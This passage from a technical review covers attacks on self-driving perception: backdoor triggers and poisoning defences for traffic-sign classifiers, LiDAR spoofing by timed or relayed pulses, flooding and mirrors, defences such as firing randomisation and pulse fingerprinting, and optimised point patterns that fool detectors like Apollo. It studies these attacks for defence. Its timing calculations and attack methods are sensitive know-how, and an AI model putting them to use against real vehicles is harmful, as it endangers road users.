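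### Triggers that fill the scene, and recent comparisons

Some defences alter each image just before the finished network classifies it. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found that moving a small square trigger by two or three pixels cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. Shrinking the image and padding its edges cut success to 1.6% in one network. A trigger that surrounds the sign would still surround it after such a change, although padding would cover part of the trigger in a tight crop. Li and colleagues also explain that attackers can respond by varying the poisoned images during training, so that the trigger keeps working after common transformations. Photographs of a real wall would already contain much of this variation.

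In the same study, the results of fine-pruning depended on the network. In one network, an attack that used correctly labelled poisoned examples still succeeded 18.9% of the time after fine-pruning. In another, fine-pruning almost eliminated the attack but reduced accuracy on clean data from 91.3% to 72.6%.

*The Last Line of Defense* is a broader independent comparison of 15 defences, based on more than 3,000 experiments. It tests spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse but not activation clustering or fine-pruning, and it does not cover traffic signs or a colour trigger. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors found successful patch attacks in several kinds of network but missed a successful clean-label attack called Narcissus. Small, localised triggers were generally easier to detect than triggers that blended into the image's content.

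Spectral signatures performed poorly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average attack success rate with this defence was 41% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned and 95% when 20% were. Each class has only 500 training images, so a wrong-label attack on 1% of the whole set can add another 500 to the target class, leaving half of it poisoned. Tran and colleagues' proof requires the poisoned share to be below half. This probably explains some of the failures, and the defence would not have the same problem with a small attack on a large sign class.

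On ImageNet, the most realistic of the three datasets, only Metasift, which screens the data before training, kept accuracy high (about 66–80%) and attack success at or below 1%. The other defences left the backdoor working, made the classifier nearly useless, or did not finish running. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift reduced average accuracy to about 12%. Abad, Krček and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved these results. They also found that many defences lower accuracy when there is no attack, a loss that a car manufacturer would have to accept on every clean model.

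*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) compares a training-time defence called HARVEY with four others that need no trusted clean data, in tests that include German traffic signs. HARVEY's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they also tested HARVEY against an attacker who adapts to it.

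## How the timing of a laser pulse sets the reported distance

A LiDAR that times its pulses computes the distance d to a surface from the time of flight t:

d = c · t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond (ns, a billionth of a second). We divide by two because the pulse travels out and back. An error of 1 ns in t changes the reported distance by about 15 cm.

When a car's LiDAR fires a pulse at a wall 50 m away, the light returns after about 334 ns and the sensor reports 50 m. If the sensor instead accepts light from another source 133 ns after firing, it reports 20 m, even though its clock and arithmetic are both correct.

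A LiDAR accepts returns only for a short interval after each pulse. As Shin, Kim and colleagues explain in *Illusion and Dazzle*, this limit keeps it from confusing the echoes of successive pulses and sets its maximum range. For a range of 100 m, the interval is 667 ns. An attacker's light must arrive within the interval and from a direction in which the receiver is sensitive. A LiDAR that rotates 20 times a second turns only 0.0048° in 667 ns, so in theory its receiver could be almost insensitive to light from the side. In practice, receivers accept light from a wider angle, which lets an attacker in one place affect more of the scan.

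### Reacting to a pulse and predicting it

If an attacker places a device 15 m from the LiDAR, just beside the line to the wall, the edge of the spreading laser beam reaches the device and the rest continues to the wall. The LiDAR's pulse takes 50 ns to reach the device, and any light the device sends takes another 50 ns to reach the LiDAR. The table gives the timing for false points at several distances.

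| False point at | Light must reach the LiDAR | Light must leave the device | Can the attacker simply react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 33 ns after firing | 17 ns before firing | No |
| 8 m | 53 ns after firing | 3 ns after firing | No |
| 15 m | 100 ns after firing | 50 ns after firing | Only with no delay at all |
| 20 m | 133 ns after firing | 83 ns after firing | Yes, within 33 ns |
| 70 m | 467 ns after firing | 417 ns after firing | Yes, within 367 ns |

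An attacker who waits for the pulse before responding cannot create a false point nearer to the sensor than the attacker's device. Delays in the equipment push the nearest possible point further away. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues sent a LiDAR's pulses straight back to it and could not produce a false point nearer than 20 m, although the real wall was 1 m from the sensor. They attributed the 20 m to a 64 ns delay in their cables and circuits, but by the formula that delay adds only 9.6 m. They seem to have counted one-way travel, so another delay probably caused the rest. With a 64 ns delay, the attacker in the example could not place a point nearer than about 25 m.

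To place the point at 8 m, the device must emit light 47 ns before the LiDAR's pulse reaches it. For any point nearer than 7.5 m, half the device's distance, it must emit light before the LiDAR fires. The attacker therefore has to predict when the LiDAR will fire, and an error of 1 ns moves the point by 15 cm. A steady firing pattern makes this prediction possible, as it did for Cao and colleagues. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues call this approach synchronised spoofing in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023).

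The attacker can also aim at a wall instead of the sensor. Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* (2015) describes a pulse that bounces off the wall into the LiDAR, so the false point appears in the wall's direction wherever the attacker stands. If the wall is 50 m from the sensor, light takes 167 ns to travel between them. To produce a point at 20 m, the pulse must hit the wall 33 ns before the LiDAR fires, so the attacker must also predict when it will fire.

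### Which return the sensor keeps

False light can have three results:

- The sensor reports a real surface too near, because it keeps an early false return and drops the true one.
- It reports a real surface too far away, because it keeps a late false return and drops the true one.
- It reports a point in empty space, in a direction where it would otherwise have reported nothing.

In the first two cases the car loses a correct measurement, while in the third it gains a false point without losing a correct one. The outcome depends partly on which return the sensor keeps when several arrive. This can happen without an attack, for example when part of a pulse hits the edge of an object and the rest continues to a surface behind it. The table shows what the sensor reports under four rules for choosing a return, both for the wall at 50 m and for a direction with nothing in range.

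| Sensor keeps | Wall at 50 m, false return at 133 ns | Wall at 50 m, false return at 467 ns | Nothing in range, false return at 133 ns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First return | 20 m | 50 m | 20 m |
| Strongest return | 20 m if the false light is stronger, otherwise 50 m | 70 m if the false light is stronger, otherwise 50 m | 20 m |
| Last return | 50 m | 70 m | 20 m |
| Two returns | 20 m and 50 m | 50 m and 70 m | 20 m |

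If the sensor keeps the first return, an attacker can't make the wall appear further away, and if it keeps the last, an attacker can't make it appear nearer. Neither rule stops false points in open space. Keeping the strongest return allows all three attacks, because the attacker's light usually comes straight from a laser and is stronger than a true return, which is only the part of a pulse that a surface scatters back. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sensor first records the strength of the incoming light over the whole listening time, then picks a peak and discards the rest. That recording often still contains the wall's true return when the point cloud wrongly puts the wall at 20 m.

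A sensor that keeps two returns still records the wall in this example, but later software must determine which point is real. The LiDAR that Shin and colleagues studied could report the last return, the strongest, or both, and the one that Petit and colleagues used could report up to three. Robohub suggests treating double returns across a whole region as a sign of attack, since natural ones should form a different pattern. An attacker who sends several false pulses could still fill every return the sensor can report, leaving out the true one.

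A false return can also make a surface vanish by making it seem too near. Sato and colleagues note that most LiDARs discard points below a minimum distance, where their measurements are unreliable. If the minimum is 1 m, light that arrives less than about 7 ns after firing removes the wall from the point cloud, provided that the sensor keeps the first return or that the false return is stronger than the real one. The attacker must predict accurately when the sensor will fire, and the attack fails on a sensor with no minimum distance. If the sensor keeps the last return, a false return near the end of the listening time instead moves the wall to the edge of the sensor's range.

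### Firing randomisation

If the LiDAR shifts each firing by an unpredictable amount, an attacker who relies on prediction can no longer choose the distance at which a false point appears. Suppose the attacker times a pulse to arrive 133 ns after the expected firing, aiming for a point at 20 m. If the sensor fires 60 ns late, the pulse arrives 73 ns after the actual firing and the point appears at 11 m. If it fires 60 ns early, the point appears at 29 m. Shifts of up to 100 ns either way scatter the false points between 5 m and 35 m. The wall still appears at 50 m, because the sensor times its echo from the actual firing.

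False points meant to form the flat back of a car would therefore spread into a cloud 30 m deep. If all shifts in the range are equally likely, each point has a 3.3% chance of landing within half a metre of its intended distance. The chance that five particular points all do so is about one in 24 million.

Robohub claims that varying the pulse timing by a few nanoseconds would turn a false object into a cloud of noise, but by the formula a shift of 3 ns moves a point by only 45 cm. This would blur the outline of a false car but still leave a cluster of points roughly where the attacker wanted it. Sato and colleagues likewise found that an attacker may still be able to inject some points if the randomisation is too weak. On a rotating LiDAR, the timing also determines the direction of each pulse. Shin and colleagues recommend varying the firing times slightly by electronic means while keeping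 the rotation constant, because irregular rotation would cause wear.

Randomising the firing times does not stop an attacker who reacts to each pulse, because the attacker can tell from its arrival when the sensor fired. With fast enough equipment, the attacker 15 m away can still place a point at 20 m. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on a car's estimate of its own position, describes randomised firing as an effective defence against injected points, but leaves to future work attacks that relay the sensor's own pulses.

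Randomising the sensor's timing also does not stop an attacker who floods the receiver with pulses. If the interval between false pulses is shorter than the sensor's listening time, at least one arrives during every measurement, whatever the sensor's timing. Flooding is better suited to removing objects than to injecting them, because the attacker can scatter the points that belong to a real car but cannot arrange points into the shape of a false one.

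Petit and colleagues propose a related defence in which the sensor occasionally skips a pulse but keeps its receiver on. Any return during that time must be foreign light or a very late echo, so the sensor could detect both flooding and false pulses timed by predicting when it will fire. It would miss an attacker who only responds to the sensor's pulses, because that attacker would send nothing when a pulse is skipped. The sensor also loses a measurement with each skipped pulse, though Petit and colleagues expect a few missing points to matter little at close range.

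### Pulse fingerprinting

Randomised firing hides when a measurement begins, and pulse fingerprinting lets the sensor check whether returning light is its own. Manufacturers do not publish their methods, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, believe that current products send two pulses for each measurement and vary the interval between them. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, give the example of a 300 ns interval for one measurement and a 480 ns interval for the next. The sensor accepts only pairs of returns with the expected interval.

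In the wall example, a single false pulse at 133 ns would now have no effect. To produce a point at 20 m by prediction, the attacker would have to send two pulses, the first at the right moment and the second after an interval that the sensor sets at random.

However, the sensor has to tolerate small errors in the interval between pulses, so a rapid stream of false pulses can match the interval by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues estimate the chance of a match as the tolerance divided by the time between false pulses, capped at 100%. With an invented tolerance of 5 ns, the chance for each measurement would be 1% if false pulses were 500 ns apart and 10% if they were 50 ns apart. Faster firing overheats the attacker's laser and weakens its light, so the protection depends partly on the limits of the attacker's equipment.

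An attacker can also copy the pair, using a device that receives both pulses and sends them back with the same interval between them. This reproduces the fingerprint without the attacker having to know it. The copy still takes time to travel, so the false point cannot appear nearer than the device. Shin and colleagues likewise concluded that randomised pulse shapes in general can prevent false points nearer than the attacker but not those further away. Fingerprinting and strong randomisation therefore both protect best against false obstacles directly in front of the car, unless the attacker's device is that close.

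Nonaka and colleagues propose making the code harder to match by chance by varying the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the interval. One pair might have strengths in the ratio 5:3 and the next 4:5. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their light, so the ratio stays the same unless the light is strong enough to saturate the receiver. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require further defences. Adding more pulses would also make the code harder to match, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that it would increase the laser power, which could endanger people's eyes. Keeping the total power the same would weaken each pulse and reduce the sensor's range.

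Even a perfect fingerprint only rejects false light. If strong false pulses hide the wall's return, the sensor reports no distance instead of a wrong one, and the car still fails to detect the wall. Yoshida and colleagues propose recovering the true return from the full recording of incoming light. Many LiDARs fire several beams at once, and the attacker's beam is wide enough to reach all their receivers, so the same false pattern appears in each recording. The true returns differ depending on the surface each beam hits.

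### LiDARs that measure frequency

A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR sends out a continuous beam instead of timing separate pulses. The beam's frequency rises steadily, and the LiDAR mixes the returning light with the light it is sending at that moment. The returning light left earlier, so its frequency is lower, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the delay. If the frequency rises by 100 MHz every microsecond, the wall at 50 m produces a difference of 33.4 MHz. A difference of 13.3 MHz would mean a distance of 20 m.

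A stray laser pulse arriving at 133 ns would not produce a point at 20 m on such a sensor. The attacker's light would have to stay 13.3 MHz below the frequency of the outgoing light throughout the sweep to produce one. A 1,550 nm laser that is off by 0.01 nm differs in frequency by more than 1,000 MHz, far outside the range of differences in this example. Ordinary lasers, sunlight and other LiDARs are therefore unlikely to imitate a return.

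An attacker who copies the sensor's own light does not need to match its frequency independently. Copying also weakens the rule that an attacker who reacts to the sensor cannot make a point nearer than the attacking device. Light sent straight back by a device 15 m away would arrive with a frequency difference of 10 MHz. Without predicting anything, the attacker could raise the frequency of that light by 4.7 MHz, which would reduce the difference to 5.3 MHz, corresponding to 8 m.

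Many designs have a partial safeguard because they must separate distance from motion. An approaching object also raises the frequency of the light it reflects (the Doppler shift). The sensor can tell this shift from a change in distance by comparing a rising sweep with a falling one. A constant increase of 4.7 MHz would then look like an object at 15 m approaching at 3.6 metres per second. To place a stationary point at 8 m, the attacker would have to reverse the change in frequency whenever the sweep reversed.

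Car radars have used the same principle for longer, and they can still be spoofed. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) cites an earlier attack that falsified the distance on such a radar, though not the speed. In *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, Graff and Humphreys (2023) explain that the attacker must estimate the radar's sweep, timing and frequency very accurately, and correct for relative motion and clock errors. They consider this difficult with off-the-shelf equipment, and tested their techniques only in simulation. Light has a far higher frequency than radar, so it is even harder to imitate independently, but this does not rule out an attack that copies the sensor's beam.

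The evidence that FMCW LiDAR is safe from spoofing is mostly theoretical. Nonaka and colleagues credit it with "some inherent robustness" but did not test it, and the papers they cite in support are about sensor designs. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDARs, none of which was an FMCW model. Nonaka and colleagues add that high cost limits the use of FMCW sensors in cars, so even if tests showed that they resist spoofing, that would not protect the many vehicles whose LiDARs time pulses.

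## Laboratory measurements on real LiDAR sensors

Researchers have tested spoofing on real LiDARs since 2015, nearly always on sensors that measure distance by timing laser pulses. In a typical test, the LiDAR is stationary, the attacker's equipment is a few metres away, and the researchers look for false or missing points in the point cloud. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of false points researchers could produce on the widely studied Velodyne VLP-16 rose from ten to more than 6,000.

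### False walls and a row of ten points

Petit and colleagues worked indoors with an ibeo LUX 3, an early automotive sensor that scans in four flat layers. A real wall stood 1 m in front of the sensor. When they sent the sensor's pulses straight back, it reported extra echoes at 20 m and 50 m. They then sent back delayed copies of the pulses, which produced one false wall at about 50 m, or several at 40, 50 and 70 m. They could choose the distance and number of the false walls but not their shape, and could not place one nearer than their equipment. The real wall stayed in the data, and the sensor listed the copies as second and third echoes.

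The sensor's built-in software labelled the false walls "unknown big" and sometimes "car", but it could not track them reliably. It registered one false wall as three new objects in less than half a second. Petit and colleagues say their hardware cost less than $60, which seems to leave out the laboratory pulse generators they used to time the copies.

Shin and colleagues overcame the distance limit in 2017. They attacked the VLP-16, a first-generation rotating sensor with 16 lasers, which fires so regularly that they could predict later pulses from a single one. With their equipment 12 m from the sensor, they made false points appear between the two. They produced at most ten points at once, in a row about 2° wide. A car travelling at 60 mph needs 55 m to brake, and they calculated that 2° at that distance corresponds to 1.9 m, almost the width of a car. But ten points side by side have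 hardly any height, so they look little like the back of a real vehicle.

Shin and colleagues also shone continuous light at the sensor. Weak light produced scattered false points across a sector of up to 20°, and strong light made a metal plate about 40 cm square disappear from the sensor's output. When the strong light hit the sensor's curved cover at an angle, false points appeared in directions other than the source's, probably because the glass bent or reflected the light. An attacker in the next lane might therefore affect what the sensor reports straight ahead, although the researchers showed this only with scattered points.

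### From ten points to the shape of a car

Later groups raised the number of spoofed points on the VLP-16 to 60 in 2019 and 200 in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). Even 200 points is far too few to imitate a nearby car, which produces about 2,000 points across 15° of the sensor's view, according to Sato and colleagues. Attackers with 200 points had to look for weaknesses in the detection software that would make it accept a sparse pattern as a vehicle.

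*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) reports injecting up to 4,200 points. Its equipment measures the target LiDAR's scanning cycle, and its software converts the coordinates of chosen points into signals for the laser, so the researchers could inject a particular shape. They demonstrated four attacks on two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. Two created a false object and two hid a real one. One of each kind used an arrangement of points optimised to mislead the detector. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, likewise describes the injected points as having the correct shape and location.

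At about the same time, Sato and colleagues produced between 6,131 and 6,575 false points on a VLP-16 indoors, with the spoofing equipment 2 to 10 m away. The points covered more than 80° of the sensor's view, so an attacker could create the shape of a complete car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. Within one scan, individual points were typically about 10 cm nearer or farther than intended. The entire pattern also shifted by about 35 cm from one scan to the next, which tracking software might register as jitter.

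| Study | Sensor | False points | What the researchers could control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | ibeo LUX 3 | About 200, according to Sato and colleagues | Distance and number of false walls, all beyond the equipment |
| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | VLP-16 | 10 | Distance of a short row, including nearer than the equipment |
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2020 | VLP-16 | 200 | Distance and direction of points |
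| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | Two commercial LiDARs | 4,200 | Shape and position |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | VLP-16 | 6,131–6,575 indoors | Shape and position, with measured errors |

Sato and colleagues counted false points by placing the sensor 5 m from a wall and checking the brightness of each return. On a scale from 0 to 255, returns from the wall measured below 70 and those from the attack laser above 200. They estimate that this method finds 96% of the altered points. It works because they deliberately used a bright laser. A car could not safely apply the same rule on the road, because number plates and traffic signs also reflect strongly.

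The groups disagree about whether daylight weakens spoofing. In *You Can't See Me*, a study of how to make obstacles disappear, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) could affect about 4,000 points indoors but fewer than 1,800 outdoors. Sato and colleagues found no such drop and suspect that the earlier group's beam spread out too much. However, they report a light level of 70 lux for their outdoor test, which is closer to dusk than to daylight. Unless that figure is a misprint, their test is weak evidence about bright sunshine.

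### Seven sensors under the same attack

Most earlier groups had tested only the VLP-16, so nobody knew whether their results applied to other LiDARs. Sato and colleagues gathered nine LiDARs. Three were first-generation Velodyne sensors, and six were newer models from 2019 to 2021, including spinning, mirror-steered and flash designs. The team reports point counts for seven of the nine.

Of the sensors tested, only the VLP-16 allowed the attacker to draw a chosen shape. This was not possible on the VLP-32c, also a first-generation sensor, because it fires two lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach both receivers, so false points always came in pairs at the same distance. The attacker could still inject thousands of points, but could not control each one separately.

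The newer sensors either randomise their firing times or fingerprint their pulses, so Sato and colleagues could not predict when or how the sensors would fire. Instead, they flooded these sensors with rapid pulses and counted what got through. In the table, the injection figures for the two Velodyne sensors come from predicted pulses, and all other figures come from flooding.

| Sensor | Generation | Relevant feature | False points injected | True points removed |
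|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | First | Fires one laser at a time | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | First | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Newer | Randomised firing | 28 | 28 |
| Robosense Helios | Newer | Randomised firing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Newer | Randomised firing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Newer | Randomised firing | 321 | About 206,000 |
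| Hesai XT32 | Newer | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The counts are hard to compare directly because the sensors record different numbers of points. The Horizon's 19,182 false points formed a cloud of noise that hid the outline of the laboratory, so they do not show that an attacker could create the shape of a car. The low figure for the OS1-32 does not show that its randomisation works, because the sensor uses an uncommon wavelength and the researchers could not buy a strong enough laser at that wavelength. The L515 also uses an uncommon wavelength, but it has no filter to block other light, so the common type of laser still removed over 90% of its points in the affected sector.

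### How much the two protections help against a false car

To estimate how well an attacker could inject a false car, Sato and colleagues added the measured errors to the points of a simulated vehicle placed between 0 and 14 m ahead. They then ran five detectors on the result. Without randomisation, the detectors found the false car in 80–100% of cases. With the randomisation levels of the newer sensors, the average detection rate fell to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector.

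The training data mattered more than the design of the detector. The researchers tested versions of one detector, PointPillars, trained on five different datasets. With randomised firing, the version trained on Baidu Apollo's data detected the false car in 10% of cases on average, while the version trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, detected it every time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect vehicles mostly hidden behind others but also makes it mistake a few scattered false points for a car.

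Some of these figures may overstate how well randomisation works. The timing of the sensor with the weakest randomisation varied by about 5 ns, which moves a point by 0.75 m according to the formula in the previous section. The paper's simulation used 1.5 m, and its other distances also seem to be about twice what the formula gives. The paper does recommend a spread of at least 0.75 m for future sensors, which agrees with the formula.

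Fingerprinting was much less effective against false cars. The XT32 accepted about 100 false points by chance, and Sato and colleagues modelled this by keeping a random 100 points of the simulated vehicle. The attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average. They suggest that the manufacturer designed the fingerprint to avoid interference between LiDARs, which requires less randomness than stopping an attacker.

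### Making an obstacle disappear

Removing an obstacle from the data differs from giving it a false distance. If a wall at 50 m appears at 70 m, the car still detects a wall but may brake too late. If the wall's points are missing, the data contain no obstacle in that direction. A LiDAR also gets no return from open sky or from surfaces that absorb its light, and Petit and colleagues point out that the sensor treats a missing return as empty space.

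Cao and colleagues removed real obstacles from VLP-16 data by exploiting the filter on very near returns described in the previous section. The sensor kept their strong false return instead of the weaker one from the real obstacle, and the filter then deleted the false return. This leaves no false object for the detector to examine. The attacker also does not need to arrange the false points in a shape, because the filter deletes every point inside the minimum distance.

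Either the sensor or the software that processes its data may filter out points that are too close. Cao and colleagues list separate minimum distances in sensor manuals, the programs that read the sensor's data, and the driving software Apollo and Autoware. These distances range from zero to 2 m, so a false point that one system deletes may remain in another. The attack also fails on the XT32, which can measure down to zero distance.

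Cao and colleagues could remove points across 45° of the sensor's view. At distance d, an affected angle Δθ hides a strip of width

2d · sin(Δθ/2)

An angle of 45° at 10 m corresponds to a gap of about 7.7 m, roughly two traffic lanes. The attacker can therefore stand well to one side of a pedestrian and still hide them. But a gap this wide may also reveal the attack. Cao and colleagues tested a check based on the horizontal direction of the points, which detected all the attacks in their recordings and correctly passed 99.98% of the clean data. A second check, for false shadows, detected 91.2% of attacks but raised a false alarm on 17.5% of the clean data.

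Randomised firing defeats this method but not flooding, which doesn't require predicting when the sensor will fire. When Sato and colleagues flooded a sensor, the true points moved to random distances or out of the sensor's range, and the shape of the obstacle disappeared. On the VLP-16, flooding removed 78% of the points in the affected sector, compared with 97% for predicted pulses. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector failed to find any of five parked cars for more than ten seconds.

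The researchers then simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. When the flood began 18 m or more before the obstacle, the car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. Randomised firing, which the Helios uses, had reduced removal by 35% on average in tests on detectors alone, but it did not prevent these crashes. The car never crashed with the XT32, because the sensor's fingerprinting rejects most of the flood and the detector can find a vehicle even when 100 of its points are missing. Fingerprinting is weak against false cars but strong against removal, largely because detectors need few points to report a vehicle.

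That result may hold only against an attacker who does not adapt. *WIP* (Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues, 2024) has since presented a version of the flood designed to bypass pulse fingerprinting.

In one case, Sato and colleagues made an obstacle disappear simply by sending a sensor's light back to it. The sensor, the Leddar Pixell, is a flash LiDAR, which illuminates and receives light from a wide area at once. The returned light shifted an entire row of its measurements far into the distance, leaving no points at the obstacle's true position. On a rotating sensor, the same method affects only the narrow sector that faces the attacker.

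### False and missing points from mirrors

An attacker can produce similar errors without sending out any light. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used flat mirrors to redirect the LiDAR's own pulses. If a mirror sends a pulse off towards the sky, nothing comes back, and any obstacle behind the mirror is absent from the point cloud. If the redirected pulse hits another object, the light can return by the same route. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it reports a point behind the mirror at a distance of

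d = d_LM + d_MS

Here d_LM is the distance from the sensor to the mirror, and d_MS is the distance from the mirror to the second object. If the mirror is 8 m away and the object is 4 m from the mirror, the sensor reports a point 12 m away in the direction of the mirror.

The researchers mounted an Ouster OS1-128, a sensor with 128 vertical channels, on the roof of a test vehicle. To hide a traffic cone, they placed a 60 by 40 cm mirror in front of it. To add a false obstacle, they built a larger mirror from 30 cm tiles. The mirrors cost about $60 in total. In one scenario, a mirror on a street corner reflects pulses onto the car's own side, creating a false obstacle in the path of its turn.

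Randomised firing and pulse fingerprinting should not help against a mirror, because the returning light is the sensor's own pulse and has the right timing and pattern. The attacker also does not need to aim at a moving sensor or know which model the car uses. However, the attacker has less control, because the false point can never be nearer than the mirror and exists only while the car is at an angle from which the mirror reflects something useful. The mirror must also stand in plain view, where passers-by and the car's cameras could detect it, although an attacker might disguise it as part of a sign or a utility box.

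The reflection of a parked car or a wall in a flat mirror stays at a fixed place behind the mirror as the LiDAR approaches, so it should give tracking software a steadier object than the false walls from the early laser attacks of 2015. The approaching car's own reflection would move, and if the mirror faced the car directly, that reflection would look like an oncoming vehicle.

### Recovering the scene under jamming

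Sato and colleagues suggest that software could recognise a flood by the random, salt-and-pepper pattern it leaves in the point cloud, which rarely occurs naturally. The car could then detect the attack, but not whether a pedestrian stands in the affected sector. Yoshida and colleagues argue that software cannot determine this from the finished point cloud, because jamming leaves almost random noise with no trace of the original shapes.

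As described in the previous section, they propose using a neural network to look for the true echoes in the full recording of incoming light. A car manufacturer could not add this method by updating the obstacle detector, because most sensors discard the recording before sending out their data. The method also cannot recover an echo that the receiver never registered. The strong continuous light that Shin and colleagues used pushed the receiver to its maximum output, at which a small additional echo makes no difference. Like other systems that fill in missing data, the network might also reconstruct a plausible empty road where it has too little evidence of an obstacle. Testing it on scenes with and without a hidden pedestrian would show how often that happens.

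### From a stationary sensor to a moving car

These experiments show that attacks can make commercial LiDARs register surfaces at false distances, points in empty space, and gaps where real obstacles stand. They give much weaker evidence about how a car would respond. Shin and colleagues could not test whether software would recognise or track their ten points, because Velodyne supplied no such software with the sensor. The crashes Sato and colleagues report happened in a simulator, where the attack covered its target perfectly from the start.

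Distance and movement would make attacks harder on the road than in a laboratory. Petit and colleagues did not test at long range, and warn that the gaps between a LiDAR's pulses widen with distance, so a small light detector far away may miss them all. That would stop an attacker who needs to receive the pulses, but not one who floods the sensor. An attacker at the roadside would also have to keep the beam on a receiver a few centimetres across while the car drives past.

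Sato and colleagues could not obtain the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its robotaxis, because Waymo does not sell them, and they did not test sensors that use 1,550 nm light. Their results therefore apply most directly to research vehicles and to cars with the commercial LiDAR models they tested.

Yahia and colleagues came closest to testing a complete car. They report that their test vehicle, which ran Autoware, braked hard because of a false obstacle created by a mirror. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later moved their laser-attack equipment from the laboratory to a closed private road and aimed it at a moving vehicle.

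## Tests of whether false points become a false obstacle

An attacker's false points affect the car only if they closely enough resemble the objects in the detector's training data. The detector has learned from labelled scans how cars, pedestrians and cyclists usually appear in a point cloud, and it gives each candidate object in a new scan a confidence score. The driving software ignores candidates that score below a threshold.

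### Plain and optimised points against Baidu Apollo

Cao and colleagues tested this on the Apollo software. Apollo discards points that lie off the road, then divides a top-down view of the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. For each cell it computes eight features, including the number of points and their greatest and average height. A neural network uses these features to estimate the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle (its "objectness") and a confidence in the detection (its "positiveness"). Apollo joins cells with an objectness above 0.5 into clusters and keeps a cluster if its average positiveness is above 0.1.

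Apollo reported no obstacle in any test of plain spoofed patterns. The researchers replayed false points from their own attack and from that of Shin and colleagues, placed the points in 100 directions around the car, and tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each. One likely reason for the failures is that their equipment covered only 8° of the sensor's view, about half the width of a nearby car.

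They then had a computer search for the rotation, distance and height of the pattern that would make this sum small:

Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) · M

The sum runs over all the cells, and M is a weight that is largest at the position the attacker has chosen. The sum shrinks as the network becomes more confident that an obstacle stands there. An ordinary search often got stuck at a poor solution, but starting it from many positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3% across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points. The study's headline success rate of about 75% applies to attacks with 60 points and the false obstacle 2–8 metres ahead.

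Many of the points in these obstacles were ground reflections that Apollo had added. One obstacle that the researchers made from 20 false points contained 283 points when Apollo reported it. The grid keeps only a summary of the heights in each cell, so Apollo cannot cleanly separate the road surface from an object above it. Cao and colleagues recommend removing ground reflections before building the grid.

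The researchers produced the false points with real attack hardware, but only indoors and against a stationary VLP-16. They then adjusted the points digitally and added them to 300 scans that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, with a different, 64-laser sensor. They ran Apollo's detection software on the modified scans. With 60 points, a pattern that succeeded in one scan also worked, on average, in more than 75% of the next 15 scans, which covered about 1.5 seconds.

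The researchers tested the driving decisions in Apollo's simulator. In one run, the false obstacle brought the car from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. In another, it kept the car waiting at a green light. The simulator does not model physics, so the simulated car does exactly what the software plans. The first run therefore shows that Apollo's software planned a stop, but not how a real car would have braked. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than most road cars can manage.

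### Why sparse points pass as a car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* investigated why 60 points could pass as a nearby car when a real one returns about 2,000. The researchers used a newer Apollo model, PointPillars and PointRCNN, which process point clouds in different ways. Twenty optimised patterns that fooled Apollo all failed on the other two, so the optimisation had exploited features of one network. But the researchers suspected that all three detectors shared a more general weakness.

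A real car returns few points if it is far away or if another object hides most of it. A detector has to find such cars, but it should reject an equally sparse set of points a few metres ahead with nothing in front of it. To test whether detectors do so, the researchers took the points from 100 partly hidden cars in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings from Karlsruhe, and moved them to 5–8 metres in front of the sensor, with a clear view. All three detectors still found every car, and their confidence scores hardly changed. The same happened with points from 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. All three detected a nearby car from one set of 38 points less than 5° wide.

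In a black-box attack, the attacker copies the points of a partly hidden car from public data, or computes them from a 3D model of a car, and spoofs them at close range. The researchers added such patterns to about 15,000 KITTI scans. When a pattern had more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on each detector.

The researchers reproduced only two of the patterns with laser equipment and added the resulting points to KITTI scans. The attack succeeded 75–98% of the time, depending on the detector. In a separate simulation, position errors of around 10 cm reduced success to about 70%, so the attack tolerates some imprecision.

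The study also qualifies the 2019 finding that plain spoofing fails. Plain patterns still did poorly against PointPillars and PointRCNN but were much more successful against the newer Apollo model. The spoofing equipment could also produce about 200 points, up from about 100, so the newer software may not be the only reason for the improvement.

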